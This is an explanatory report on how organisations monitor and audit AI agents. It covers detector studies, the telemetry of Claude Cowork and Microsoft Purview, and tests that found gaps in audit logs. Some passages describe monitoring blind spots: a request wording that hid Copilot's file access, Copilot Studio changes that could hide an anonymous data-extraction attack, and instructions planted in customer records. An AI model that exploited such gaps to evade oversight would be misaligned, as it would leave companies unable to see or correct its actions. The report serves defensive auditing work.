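| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut token use by 69% and detected 59 harmful runs, compared with 66 when the model read everything. That looks like a reasonable trade-off, but the false alarm rate is uncertain. The rules flagged four of 68 safe runs (5.9%), but eight of 33 (24.2%) in a separate set.

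The detection rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude's supplier sometimes refused to process a log because of its harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Of the 59 detections, 14 were based only on a refusal, and without them the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in practice, but an analyst would receive an alert with no explanation.

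Zhang and colleagues also simulated two teams of agents, one under attack from outside and one with a compromised member. The system detected all 20 attack runs, raised no alarms on 20 harmless ones, and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than a full review. They recommend that future tests include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which are common in real offices and harder to tell from attacks.

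### Finding failures in the logs

Many agent failures involve no attacker. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied "silent" failures, in which an agent leaves the task unfinished, produces no error and ends with a fluent reply. The study used 660 simulated airline and shop customer service runs by a small Llama model, nearly all of which failed. It measured each detector by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would get 0.5.

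| What the detector uses | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's internal state | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| A language model's opinion of whether the run failed | 0.433 |

The best detector needs the values computed inside the model as it runs, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't get. Counting steps needs only an ordinary log and did better than analysing the text. But simple measures don't transfer well from one set of tasks to another. Transcript length, for example, scored 0.740 on the airline tasks and 0.456 on the shop tasks. The language model didn't help, because it classified 99% of the runs as failures.

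Naagarajan and Streif also looked at tools that name the step where a run went wrong. On three of their data sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the people who define the correct answer usually choose the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif looked only at failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the rule did little better than chance. A buyer should ask how much better a product performs than this rule.

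*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions by teams of agents solving puzzles. About a fifth of the actions were wrong. The best detector, a conventional statistical method trained on labelled mistakes, scored 0.88 on the same measure. Versions of Gemma 4, Google's open model, scored 0.54 to 0.60 without examples to learn from. The language model detectors cost about 100 times as much to run as the conventional ones. This study and Naagarajan and Streif's both used fairly small models to read the records, so stronger models may do better.

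Few companies have thousands of labelled mistakes, but the detectors in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) did about as well with much less labelling. Ma and colleagues found that the first error in a series was generally harder to detect than the same type of error on its own. This is a problem for an investigator, who wants to find the planted instruction more than the damage that followed.

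### An illustration with 500 staff

The figures in this part are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a company has 500 staff who each make 20 requests a day, and each request produces 11 events, as Dana's did. That is 10,000 requests and 110,000 events a day. An event with only identifiers, times and similar facts might take 2 KB, and one with the full text might take 50 KB.

| Period kept | Facts only | With full text |
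|---|---|---|
| One day | 220 MB | 5.5 GB |
| 90 days | 20 GB | 495 GB |
| Six months | 40 GB | 1 TB |
| Six years | 480 GB | 12 TB |

If a SIEM costs $4 per gigabyte taken in and bulk storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, sending everything to the SIEM would cost $22 a day with full text and under $1 a day without it. Keeping six months of full text in bulk storage would cost about $20 a month.

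An alert rule that wrongly flags only 0.1% of events would still produce 110 false alarms a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes to review each one, the reviews would take more than 18 hours a day, the full working time of at least two people. At $50 an hour, that is about $920 a day, or roughly 40 times the cost of the SIEM.

#### Sampling

Keeping one trace in ten would save this company about $20 a day, but there would be a 90% chance that Dana's trace was missing when the customer complained. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem in analysis: if the decisive part of a long log is discarded early, no later step can recover it. At this size, the company should keep the facts about every event and use samples only for jobs such as measuring speed.

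An agent that works for hours might produce 1,100 events per request. The full text would then come to 550 GB a day and cost $2,200 a day in the SIEM. The facts would cost only $88 a day, so it would make sense to send those to the SIEM and put the text in bulk storage.

#### Retention

Storage costs so little here that the company should choose how long to keep the text based on privacy. If it deleted text after 30 days, the evidence would disappear just as the customer's complaint arrived, so 90 days might be better. Deleting text doesn't have to break a hash chain. In aiAuthZ's design, each row's hash covers a hash of the content rather than the text, so the company can erase the text and still verify that the action took place.

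#### Staffing

The 0.1% rate is optimistic. If the tuned rules from Zhang and colleagues flagged 5.9% of this company's safe requests, analysts would face about 590 false alarms a day. If ten of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the rules would detect about seven of them, so roughly one alert in 85 would be real. Ordinary office requests would probably cause fewer false alarms than OpenAgentSafety's tasks, which are designed to tempt agents into harm. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the automated review would cost about $440 a day with the tuned rules and $1,430 if the model read every action.

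Naagarajan and Streif found the same difficulty with their detector. When they allowed it to flag 10% of good runs, one alert in four was real if 5% of runs failed, but only about one in 17 if 1% did. They recommend using such detectors to rank runs for people to review. If the company had five hours a day for this, enough to review 30 runs, it could read the 30 with the highest scores.

It should also read a few runs with low scores to learn what the detector misses. This is slow work, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, an analyst who reads 20 random requests a day will find one about every 50 days. Naagarajan and Streif add that the alerts belong in the audit log, since somebody could otherwise use the detector to find failed runs and quietly delete them.

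## How AI products' records reach an organisation's existing monitoring

Many companies buy AI products instead of building their own agents, so the supplier decides which records exist and how customers can collect them. Suppose Dana's company replaces invoice-assistant with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs in a desktop app, on the web and on phones. Cowork reaches the finance system, the customer database and email through connectors, which are MCP servers. Dana asks it to chase overdue invoices, and it makes the same four model calls and six tool calls that invoice-assistant made.

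The records of her request go through five stages. Cowork sends events, a collector filters them, software translates their fields into a common format, the SIEM joins them with other logs, and alert rules search the result. The main evidence on these stages is the vendors' own documentation, and only testing can show whether the products work as documented.

### The events Cowork sends

Cowork exports no events until an administrator enters a collector's address in the organisation's settings. Anthropic offers the export on its Team and Enterprise plans. Sessions already under way keep their old settings, so recording begins with the next session. There are six main event types. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the field names for the first five in the table, and the current edition adds `assistant_response`:

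| Event | When Cowork sends it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | The user submits a request | Length of the request |
| `api_request` | A model call succeeds | Model, tokens, estimated cost, duration |
| `api_error` | A model call fails | Error message, status code, attempt number |
| `tool_decision` | A person or a setting allows or refuses a tool call | The decision and its source |
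| `tool_result` | A tool finishes | Success or failure, duration, size of the result |
| `assistant_response` | The model completes a reply that contains text | The text, if an administrator has switched it on |

Dana's request would produce at least 18 events: one `user_prompt`, four `api_request`, six `tool_decision`, six `tool_result` and at least one `assistant_response`. All of them have the same `prompt.id`, a random identifier that Cowork creates for each request, so one search finds everything that followed from her instruction. They also have a `session.id` for the whole conversation. If Dana then asks Cowork to chase the smaller debts too, the new request gets its own `prompt.id` with the same `session.id`.

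Each event also has a sequence number, but the count restarts when a session stops and resumes. Sorting by sequence number alone would therefore mix events from before and after the interruption. Anthropic advises sorting by time first and using the sequence number only to order events with the same timestamp.

#### Who approved the tool call

The `tool_decision` event is the most useful for finding out whether Dana approved opening the payment history. It records the decision as "accept" or "reject" and gives its source, such as "user_temporary" or "user_reject" when the user made the choice, or "config" when it came from the settings.

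Whether Cowork asks Dana for approval depends partly on the connector. By default, Anthropic requires users to approve a connector's tools in each new task, except those the connector labels as read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their tools, so Cowork treats even a lookup as a possible change. If the finance connector labels its lookup tool as read-only, Cowork can open the payment history without asking her.

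Cowork also has an "Automatically approve" mode, in which a classifier, a program that sorts requests into safe and unsafe, decides whether to allow some calls. These decisions also have "config" as their source, so that value doesn't necessarily mean an administrator wrote a rule. A second field, `classifier_verdict`, records whether the classifier allowed the call, blocked it, gave no usable answer or couldn't run. Cowork refuses the call in the last three cases, so an investigator who searched only for refusals could mistake a broken classifier for many attacks.

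#### Text and tool inputs

By default, current versions leave out the text of prompts and replies and the inputs to tools. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the names of the MCP server and its tool are also included only with the optional details. The default record of the disputed call would show that a connector tool ran for Dana, succeeded, and returned about 6 kilobytes. It wouldn't identify customer 4471, and it might not show that the tool was the one for payment histories. It does include Dana's email address, so it identifies the user better than OpenTelemetry's standard fields do.

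To add the text, the company sets a policy called `otlpContentCapture` on each user's device. The policy has separate options for prompts, replies and tool details, although in current versions switching on prompts also switches on replies. With tool details on, the customer number would appear in the event. But the policy doesn't affect scheduled tasks in the cloud or sessions that start on the web or on a phone, which send only the basic facts. If Dana made her request from her phone, the customer number would be missing even with tool details on.

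This setting also shows that a product can behave differently from its documentation. The earlier edition of Anthropic's guide said that events contain no text by default. The current edition adds that some older versions of the desktop app do send prompts, replies and tool inputs when nobody has set the policy. A company that relied on the earlier edition could have been collecting its employees' prompts without knowing it. Anthropic now advises companies that want no text to set the policy to an empty list, written `[]`. An empty string doesn't work, because the app treats the policy as unset.

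### The collector

For sessions on Dana's laptop, the app normally sends events over the laptop's network connection, so the collector can be inside the company's network. Events from cloud sessions come from Anthropic's servers, so the collector has to be reachable from the public internet. Anthropic also requires an encrypted address with a public hostname and recommends port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

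The settings page accepts an address even if it doesn't meet these requirements. Laptops can then report as usual while cloud sessions send nothing. A security team that sees thousands of events from laptops has no obvious reason to suspect that cloud events are missing. The simplest check is to run one small task in each place and see whether its events arrive.

A public collector needs its own protection, because anyone able to send it data could fill the SIEM with false events. Anthropic advises requiring a credential that can only send events, so someone who stole it couldn't read what the collector had received.

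The collector is also the place to remove sensitive details. The events include email addresses, the paths of folders that users connect to a task, and error messages from model calls, regardless of the policy on text. A folder name can reveal a planned redundancy or a customer's legal dispute, and Anthropic notes that an error message sometimes includes part of the request that caused it.

Removing the email address makes it harder to match the event to Dana's entries in the company's sign-in log, which probably identifies her by the same address. The event would still have her Anthropic account number, but the SIEM would need a list that matches account numbers to employees. A collector can send events to several destinations, so the company could instead send full events to the SIEM and versions without names to the engineers' dashboards.

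Users may also be able to interfere with the export. Telemetry in the coding agent Claude Code is off by default, and administrators can enforce it through managed settings. According to Anthropic's guide *Monitoring*, before version 2.1.217 a developer could still redirect one type of telemetry to a different collector. Current versions prevent this when the administrator has fixed the destination, but a developer can still switch off an export unless the administrator locks that setting too. A developer might do this to stop a slow connection from delaying work, without meaning to hide anything.

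### Translation into a common schema

A security schema gives all of a SIEM's logs common field names, as OpenTelemetry's conventions do for AI telemetry, so that one rule can work on every product. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a widely used open schema. Elastic, which sells search and security software, has its own, the Elastic Common Schema, and provides a ready-made translation of Claude Code's events into it. The translation puts each event's name in the common field `event.action` and keeps fields specific to Claude Code under names that begin with `claude_code`.

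A similar translation for Cowork's record of the payment history might look like this. The values and the last field name are invented.

| Cowork field | Cowork value | Common field | Translated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event name | `tool_result` | `event.action` | `tool_result` |
| `user.email` | dana@example.com | `user.email` | dana@example.com |
| `success` | "true" | `event.outcome` | success |
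| `duration_ms` | 600 | `event.duration` | 600,000,000 |
| `prompt.id` | 5b0e | None | Kept as `cowork.prompt_id` |

The duration value changes because Elastic's schema uses nanoseconds. Copying the number unchanged would make every tool call appear a million times faster than it was, and a rule that looks for slow calls would miss them all.

The last row matters more to an investigator. A general schema has obvious fields for the user, time and outcome, which all security logs record, but not for the request that led an agent to take an action. If the translation drops fields it doesn't recognise, only Dana's name, the session and the time will connect the 18 events in the SIEM. Even if it keeps them, searching for every unapproved action by two suppliers' agents requires translating each supplier's approval field separately.

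### Records the SIEM has to fetch

Anthropic's Enterprise customers have a second source, the Compliance API. This is an interface through which a customer's software can fetch records that Anthropic holds. The organisation's main owner has to switch it on. It provides transcripts of individual sessions and an Activity Feed, which lists events such as sign-ins, file uploads and changes by administrators.

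According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript contains the user's requests, the model's replies, and the tools' inputs and results. For sessions on a user's computer, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the computer, so the transcript shows what the model received and returned but not what else happened on the machine. If a script that Cowork started had opened a second payment history without returning any record of it to the model, the transcript wouldn't show it.

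For the disputed call, though, the transcript is the fullest record. It would show the tool's name, customer 4471's number and all 6 kilobytes of the payment history, which is within the default limit of 10,000 bytes per result. If a stranger had planted an instruction in the customer's contact record and later deleted it, the transcript would still contain the text the model read. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in transcripts, so the company needs to restrict who can fetch them. Transcripts leave out the model's reasoning, images and the descriptions of the tools.

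The desktop app can't rewrite what Anthropic's servers have already captured, so this record also has some of the independence that Dai and colleagues found missing from agent frameworks. If the app sends back a model reply that doesn't match any captured one, the transcript marks it as "client_asserted". This could expose an invented reply, although the customer still has to trust Anthropic's copy.

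According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, an entry under a user's name in the feed doesn't always mean that the user did something, because processes that Anthropic runs for the user can appear in the same way. An entry that a chat was "viewed" means only that an app loaded the chat, perhaps in the background, so it would be poor evidence that Dana had read Cowork's summary.

Fetching records can also create gaps. New sessions usually appear within minutes. Suppose the company's script runs every hour and requests all sessions updated since the exact time of the previous run. If a session's last model call was still being processed at the time of the previous run, both runs can miss it. Anthropic recommends setting each search's time range to start a few minutes before the previous run and discarding duplicates.

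If the company had kept invoice-assistant and built it on Anthropic's developer platform, these transcripts would not exist unless the company recorded them itself. The Compliance API also covers that platform, but Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) explains that the API records administrative changes and actions on files and other resources, not exchanges with the model.

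### Joining the records of Dana's request

The SIEM now has to connect Cowork's records to those of the systems that Cowork used. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* suggests five fields for matching the Activity Feed to other logs: a user identifier, an email address, an IP address, the name of the program that made the request, and the time. Together with the fields in Cowork's events, they give these links:

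| Records to join | Shared identifier | Where the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request and Cowork's tool calls | `prompt.id` | It holds within Cowork |
| Cowork's events and Anthropic's transcript | User and organisation identifiers | Finding the right session and call also takes the time |
| Cowork's events and the sign-in log | Email address | The collector removed it, or Dana's address changed |
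| Cowork's events and the laptop's security log | Operating-system login name | The work ran in the cloud or inside a virtual machine |
| Activity Feed and network log | IP address | Several people share the address |
| Cowork's tool call and the finance log | None, only Dana's name and the time | At the finance system |
| Cowork's tool call and the customer database log | None, only Dana's name and the time | At the database, which may not log reads at all |

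Anthropic recommends matching on the user identifier rather than the email address because the identifier never changes. But the identifier is Anthropic's own, so a customer's sign-in system is unlikely to log it unless somebody has stored it there. Many companies will probably match on email and correct the few cases where an address has changed.

The virtual machine in the fourth row is a simulated computer inside the laptop. Cowork runs code there to keep that code apart from the user's files. Security software on the laptop may detect little of what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets customers run their own security sensor there, but not in cloud sessions. This feature is still in beta.

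#### The payment history in the finance log

The link to the finance log matters most for the customer's complaint, and it depends on timing. When a tool finishes, Cowork logs a `tool_result` event that includes the duration. If the event is logged at 10:02:38.9 with a duration of 600 milliseconds, the call started at 10:02:38.3. The finance system's entry for the payment history, at 10:02:38.4, falls within the call. Dana opened the invoice herself at 10:02:31, before the call started, so the join correctly matches the event to the payment history entry.

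That works only if the clocks are synchronised. If the finance system's clock is seven seconds fast, it logs Dana's own click at 10:02:38 and Cowork's read at 10:02:45. The join then attributes Dana's click to Cowork and Cowork's read to Dana. If tool details were switched on, the SIEM could also compare customer numbers, which would catch the mistake unless both entries concerned the same customer.

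The transcript has the customer number but less precise times, because Anthropic gives every message from one model call the time of that call. If the second model call was at 10:02:20 and the third at 10:02:40, the transcript shows only that the tool ran sometime in those 20 seconds, which also include Dana's click. An investigator would do best to take the time from the event and the content from the transcript. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the event and the transcript share user and organisation identifiers.

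A trace identifier in the finance log would make this matching unnecessary. Cowork can export traces only in what Anthropic calls third-party deployments, where a company runs the desktop app with a model from another cloud provider, and this feature is also in beta. When one agent starts another, Anthropic's kit for building agents on Claude Code nests the second agent's steps under the first one's tool call, so the whole chain appears as one trace. Neither feature makes a finance product write the identifier in its own log, so the last two links in the table stay broken until the suppliers of those products add it.

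#### Tasks that run without Dana

Dana could also schedule a Cowork task that runs in the cloud every Monday to chase invoices. The Compliance API then treats an agent as the owner of each session, leaves the user field empty, and puts Dana's name in a separate field for the person who started the run. Searching the user field for Dana would miss all of these sessions. The record also has no field for the task's name or schedule, so an investigator would have to recognise the Monday task from its text.

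### Alert rules

A rule that uses only Cowork's events is easy to write. For example, it could raise an alert when one `prompt.id` has more than 50 tool calls that no person approved. Dana's six calls wouldn't trigger it.

A rule based on the join can be more specific:

```
finance log:  user opened a payment history
cowork log:   same user, tool call in progress at that moment
cowork log:   decision source = config
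then:         raise an alert
```

This would find the disputed call if the finance connector had labelled the tool as read-only and Cowork therefore hadn't asked Dana. It would also raise an alert every time Cowork opened a payment history for a good reason. A more useful version would count how many customers' histories Cowork opened for one person in an hour, and compare that with the number that is normal for that person's work.

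Alerts of this kind usually come too late to stop anything. Cowork opened the payment history at 10:02:38 and sent the reminder to the same customer 14 seconds later. Events can arrive within seconds, but entries in the Activity Feed take up to a minute and transcripts typically take minutes. Preventing an action requires a check before it happens. Anthropic offers one such check, inference hooks, which send every prompt to a server that the organisation's security team runs. The server allows or refuses the prompt before the model answers.

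Companies don't have to build all of this themselves. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of security products that can fetch the records, though they collect different things. CrowdStrike brings Claude activity into its SIEM, where customers can set up automatic responses. Datadog's integration collects audit logs from the developer platform, so it would collect nothing about Dana's conversation with Cowork. Global Relay archives conversations and files for firms subject to SEC Rule 17a-4. A manager who hears that Claude is "connected to the SIEM" should ask which records the SIEM receives.

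### How Cowork's records developed during 2026

Early in 2026, Cowork was a research preview, and most of these records didn't exist. According to an archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* from 27 March 2026, audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails for compliance not to "enable Cowork for regulated workloads". Conversations were stored on users' computers, where administrators couldn't export them.

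The OpenTelemetry export was already available, but Anthropic warned that it did not replace audit logging. The preview was also on by default for whole organisations. If Dana had made her request in March and nobody had set up a collector, the conversation on her laptop might have been the only record that an agent was involved.

In the spring, Anthropic made Cowork generally available. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced events that record which files Cowork reads or changes and whether a person or a setting approved each action, along with the shared account identifier for joining events to Compliance API records. At that point, the identifier could connect Dana's use of Cowork to her other activity in Claude, such as ordinary chats, but not to a transcript of the Cowork session.

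In August 2026, Anthropic made transcripts from Cowork and Claude Code available through the Compliance API, in beta for Enterprise customers. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists the exclusions: Claude Code on the web, Claude Code through the developer platform, and sessions that run on Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. Transcript access has since left beta, but most of the exclusions remain.

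For companies that use another cloud provider's model, the OpenTelemetry export is still the main audit trail. Anthropic recommends it for customers who switch off the telemetry the app sends to Anthropic, but says the export "isn't a complete record of a session". The exported events identify the user through a separate field, because the user may not have an Anthropic account.

Anthropic doesn't list sessions that ended before capture began for the organisation, so a company that adopted Cowork in April has roughly four months of work with no transcripts on Anthropic's servers. It may have OpenTelemetry events from that period if it set up a collector in time. Anthropic's training material for administrators now advises switching recording on before staff get access, because nobody can fill the gap later.

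### Microsoft's records

Microsoft sells AI assistants, a compliance product, a sign-in system and a SIEM, so an organisation can use Microsoft products at every stage from the AI assistant to the SIEM. Purview, the compliance product, records use of Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants. If an organisation has auditing on, Microsoft logs Copilot interactions with no further setup.

Each record shows who used Copilot, when, and in which application. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot opened to produce its answer. For each resource, the record can show its name, its sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed it, whether a policy blocked access, and whether Microsoft detected an attempt to plant instructions in it. If Dana's company kept payment histories as spreadsheets in SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service, the default record should name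 the spreadsheet that Copilot opened, whereas Cowork's default events wouldn't. It is less clear how much the record would show about a payment history in another supplier's finance product, because Microsoft's examples are mostly files and messages in its own products.

These records leave out the text of the conversation but contain an identifier for each prompt and reply, and a mark on prompts that appear to be attempts to bypass the safety rules. An investigator could learn that Copilot opened customer 4471's spreadsheet but would need another source to find out what Dana had asked for. The listed common fields also don't include token counts or approval decisions. Independent tests have found cases in which Copilot's log entries were missing altogether.

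Purview can also cover other suppliers' AI applications. The standard audit service includes records for Microsoft's own applications, but for most others the organisation has to switch on pay-as-you-go billing. For these, Microsoft charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. The paid records include AI applications that the organisation never deployed, which Purview detects through network or browser controls. An organisation that doesn't switch on the billing won't have these records.

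To detect misuse, Microsoft recommends sending Purview's logs to Sentinel, its SIEM, along with traces from the tools developers use to build agents. Matching these records to sign-in and email records should be easier than with Cowork, because Microsoft identifies the user in all of them. As with Cowork, though, the matching fails when the agent reaches a finance system that keeps its own log.

Agent 365 is Microsoft's product for managing an organisation's agents, including those the organisation built itself. The developer of invoice-assistant could add Microsoft's software kit to the program, which would then send telemetry to the administrators' console, Purview and Microsoft's security tools in a format close to OpenTelemetry's. Microsoft's guide describes both the kit and the product as previews. Because the kit works from inside the agent, it sends no telemetry from agents whose developers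 haven't added it.

Azure SRE Agent, a more specialised Microsoft product that investigates faults in cloud systems, makes nearly the opposite choices to Purview. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes nine types of event that the agent logs automatically, including every model call, every tool's inputs and outputs, handoffs between agents, and people's decisions to approve or reject an action. Every event has a trace identifier, so an engineer can follow a request from beginning to end. The fields shared by all events identify the agent and the conversation but not the user, so the engineer might have to look elsewhere to find out who the agent was acting for.

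### The products compared

| Record | On by default? | Includes text? | How it identifies the user | Retention | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork events | No, an administrator sets a collector address | Not by default in current versions | Email and account identifier | The customer decides | Team or Enterprise |
| Cowork transcripts | No, the main owner enables the Compliance API | Yes, with long tool inputs and results cut short | Account identifier and email | Six years by default for sessions on users' computers; no set period for cloud sessions | Enterprise |
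| Purview, Microsoft's AI applications | Yes, if auditing is on | No, only message identifiers | The user who made the request | Depends on the audit licence | Standard audit service |
| Purview, most other AI applications | No, needs pay-as-you-go billing | No, only message identifiers | The user who made the request | 180 days | Charge per record |
| Azure SRE Agent events | Yes | Tool inputs and outputs | No shared user field | Depends on the customer's log store | Comes with the agent |

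None of the records listed in the table give an investigator everything by default. Those that start automatically lack either the conversation or a shared field for the user. The only ones with the full conversation require an Enterprise plan, and someone has to switch them on. This is understandable because the text is the most sensitive part and the customer has to take responsibility for holding it.

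Anthropic's audit log export, a separate download for administrators, also covers 180 days. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which is 181 to 184 days. A company that relied on a 180-day record for such a system would fall one to four days short, unless it had copied the records to its own storage.

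## Tests that found entries missing from audit logs

Outsiders have tested several AI products by performing an action and then looking for its entry in the log. They found gaps, only some of which the suppliers had documented.

### Copilot answers that left no file name

When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a file, Microsoft's audit log should show which file it opened. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, was developing a feature that relied on this log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents while the log showed no access to that file. Korman found that users could cause this deliberately by phrasing the request in a certain way, and that it worked on any file Copilot could open for them.

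The flaw let someone with legitimate access, such as an employee about to join a competitor, read files without leaving the usual evidence. It didn't expose files to people without permission, because Copilot can open only what the user is already allowed to see. Pistachio describes the log as empty, whereas Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry without the file's name. Either way, an investigator who searched the log for the file would not find this access.

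Korman reported the flaw the same day. By 10 July Copilot was behaving differently, although Microsoft still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman it would release the full fix on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical".

Microsoft did not give the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws. It first said that it issues these numbers when customers must act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. heise online's *AI assistant* points out that Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue them for critical cloud flaws even when customers need not act. Microsoft then told Korman that the flaw wasn't critical. Korman concedes that this reason fits the policy.

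On 14 August Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. Korman's account gives no separate reason for that decision. The argument that customers needn't act makes sense for most cloud flaws, but it is weak for a flaw in a log, because customers with no software to update still needed to know that their older entries might be incomplete.

Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, had described the problem before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

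After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros repeated the test, and the new entries named the files. This independent check covered only one request in one organisation. The compliance copy of the conversation, which Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox, also listed the files.

### Administrative changes in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents. Microsoft's documentation said that it logged administrative changes to these agents by default. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change left no entry:

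- changing how people must sign in to an agent
- changing the agent's connection to App Insights, a monitoring service that can record its conversations
- sharing the agent with other people
- publishing a new version

The researchers created a new agent, made the documented changes and watched the log. After 30 minutes it contained only two types of entry from Copilot Studio, one for the agent's creation and one for general calls to the service. They waited 24 hours in case entries were slow to arrive, then searched again in Purview, but no more had appeared.

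Together, these gaps could hide a serious attack. Somebody with editing rights could remove the sign-in requirement, turn off the recording of conversations, publish the changed agent and then extract its data anonymously from outside. Neither the three changes nor the conversation would appear in the log, because Microsoft doesn't record those changes and logs Copilot interactions only for signed-in users. Datadog Security Labs presents this attack as a possibility and doesn't report that anyone has carried it out.

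Microsoft received Datadog Security Labs' report on 2 September 2025, reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and fixed the logging by 5 October. Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of entry now appeared. It had also reported a fifth case, but Microsoft said this was working as intended and changed the documentation to match.

By 13 November, two of the four entries, those for sign-in settings and App Insights, had stopped appearing reliably. An investigator would least want to lose these two, because they show that somebody opened an agent to strangers or stopped recording it. Microsoft announced another fix for January, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

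The original gap is well established, because Microsoft reproduced it. The evidence for the later one comes from tests by a single company, which also sells security monitoring. Microsoft failed to reproduce the later gap, but an intermittent fault can easily appear in one party's tests and not in another's, so this isn't strong evidence that the logging works.

### Amazon Bedrock and other products

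Amazon Bedrock lets companies use AI models from many suppliers. One customer turned on Bedrock's logging of model calls and sent the same short prompt to the same model through two endpoints, the addresses at which a service accepts requests. The call through the standard endpoint appeared in the log. The call through "bedrock-mantle", which accepts requests in OpenAI's format, appeared only on the bill. The accepted answer to the customer's question on Amazon's support forum, *Bedrock Mantle Endpoint Activity Missing from CloudWatch Model Invocation Logs*, calls this a known limitation.

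Amazon documents this gap, just as Anthropic documented Claude Cowork's absence from its audit logs in early 2026. A customer could still easily miss it, because AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* first describes logs "for all invocations" and mentions the exception in a note further down.

The forum answer suggests looking for the missing calls in CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity. But AWS classes these calls as "data events", which CloudTrail doesn't record by default and AWS charges extra to log. A customer who followed the advice without turning on data event logging would again find nothing. AWS added usage metrics for the endpoint on 1 June, according to its *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026). These metrics can show a sudden rise in calls, but not the content of the requests.

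An audit log can also record a call incorrectly. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) describes how CloudTrail stopped including error codes for certain failed Bedrock calls in July 2024, which made them look successful. Intruders with stolen credentials sometimes send deliberately faulty requests to find out which models they can use, and the error codes help security teams recognise this. Brucato's team at Sysdig, a security company, reported the change, and Amazon corrected it within about three weeks.

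Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* tested calls from one Copilot Studio agent to another. The calling agent's activity page showed the call, but the called agent's page showed nothing. If Dana's company had built invoice-assistant and credit-checker this way, the owner of credit-checker could not have seen there that invoice-assistant was using it. The test covered only the activity pages that agents' owners consult, so the central audit log might still have had an entry.

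Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) makes the broadest comparison. Kovrr, which sells AI governance software, gave the same task to Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the command-line agents of OpenAI, Google and GitHub, and captured their telemetry in six sessions. Four of the five recorded the command they ran and its output. Only GitHub's agent didn't record approval decisions, even though it followed OpenTelemetry's field names most closely.

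Kovrr also found telemetry that contained more than it should. GitHub's agent was supposed to stop exporting if the connection was unencrypted, but it sent 407 kilobytes, including the text of prompts, without a warning. Testing only for missing entries wouldn't detect this.

LatticeFlow AI's *Audit Log Integrity (Claude Managed Agent)* gives Anthropic's hosted agent service full marks for log completeness based only on its documentation, without testing the logs. Copilot Studio could also have scored well by that method in September 2025, when four documented entries were missing from its logs. Anthropic's service also gets full marks for immutability because nobody can edit or delete an individual event, although a customer can delete a whole session.

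### Why a log can differ from what the storage system did

When Dana opens a spreadsheet in SharePoint, the log records that she accessed the file. When Copilot opens it for her, Microsoft intends the log to have a Copilot entry instead, listing the files Copilot used. Korman considers this the right design, because an ordinary access entry would suggest that Dana had opened the file herself. But the list then has to be complete, because no ordinary entry in her name will show that a file is missing from it.

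Korman's test showed that the wording of a request could change which files the log listed. A record of file access should depend only on whether the storage system supplied the file's contents. The published accounts include no technical explanation from Microsoft, so it isn't known exactly where the file name was lost. If an AI application compiles the record of its own access, a fault in the application can affect both its answer and the record.

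Kovrr suggests asking three things about any log: who controls the software that writes it, whether it is complete or a sample, and whether it records attempts or outcomes. Agent telemetry does badly on all three because the agent's own program writes it, developers can sample it, and it records that the agent requested an action but not whether anything changed. Kovrr contrasts this with CloudTrail, which Amazon's systems write independently of the caller.

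Logs kept independently of a model can still miss entries. The Bedrock gap arose because calls took a route that bypassed the usual logging, and the Copilot Studio gap concerned changes made by people. A model did not influence the record in either case. A company is therefore safer if it compares the AI application's log with the storage system's, much as Dai and colleagues compared agents' logs with an outside record.

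### A test that an organisation can run

The published tests suggest a procedure that needs no special software:

1. **List the expected entries.** Before starting, write down which entry each action should produce and which fields it should contain, according to the supplier's documentation.
2. **Prepare test files.** Give them unusual names and make sure nobody else opens them, so that any entry about them must come from the test.
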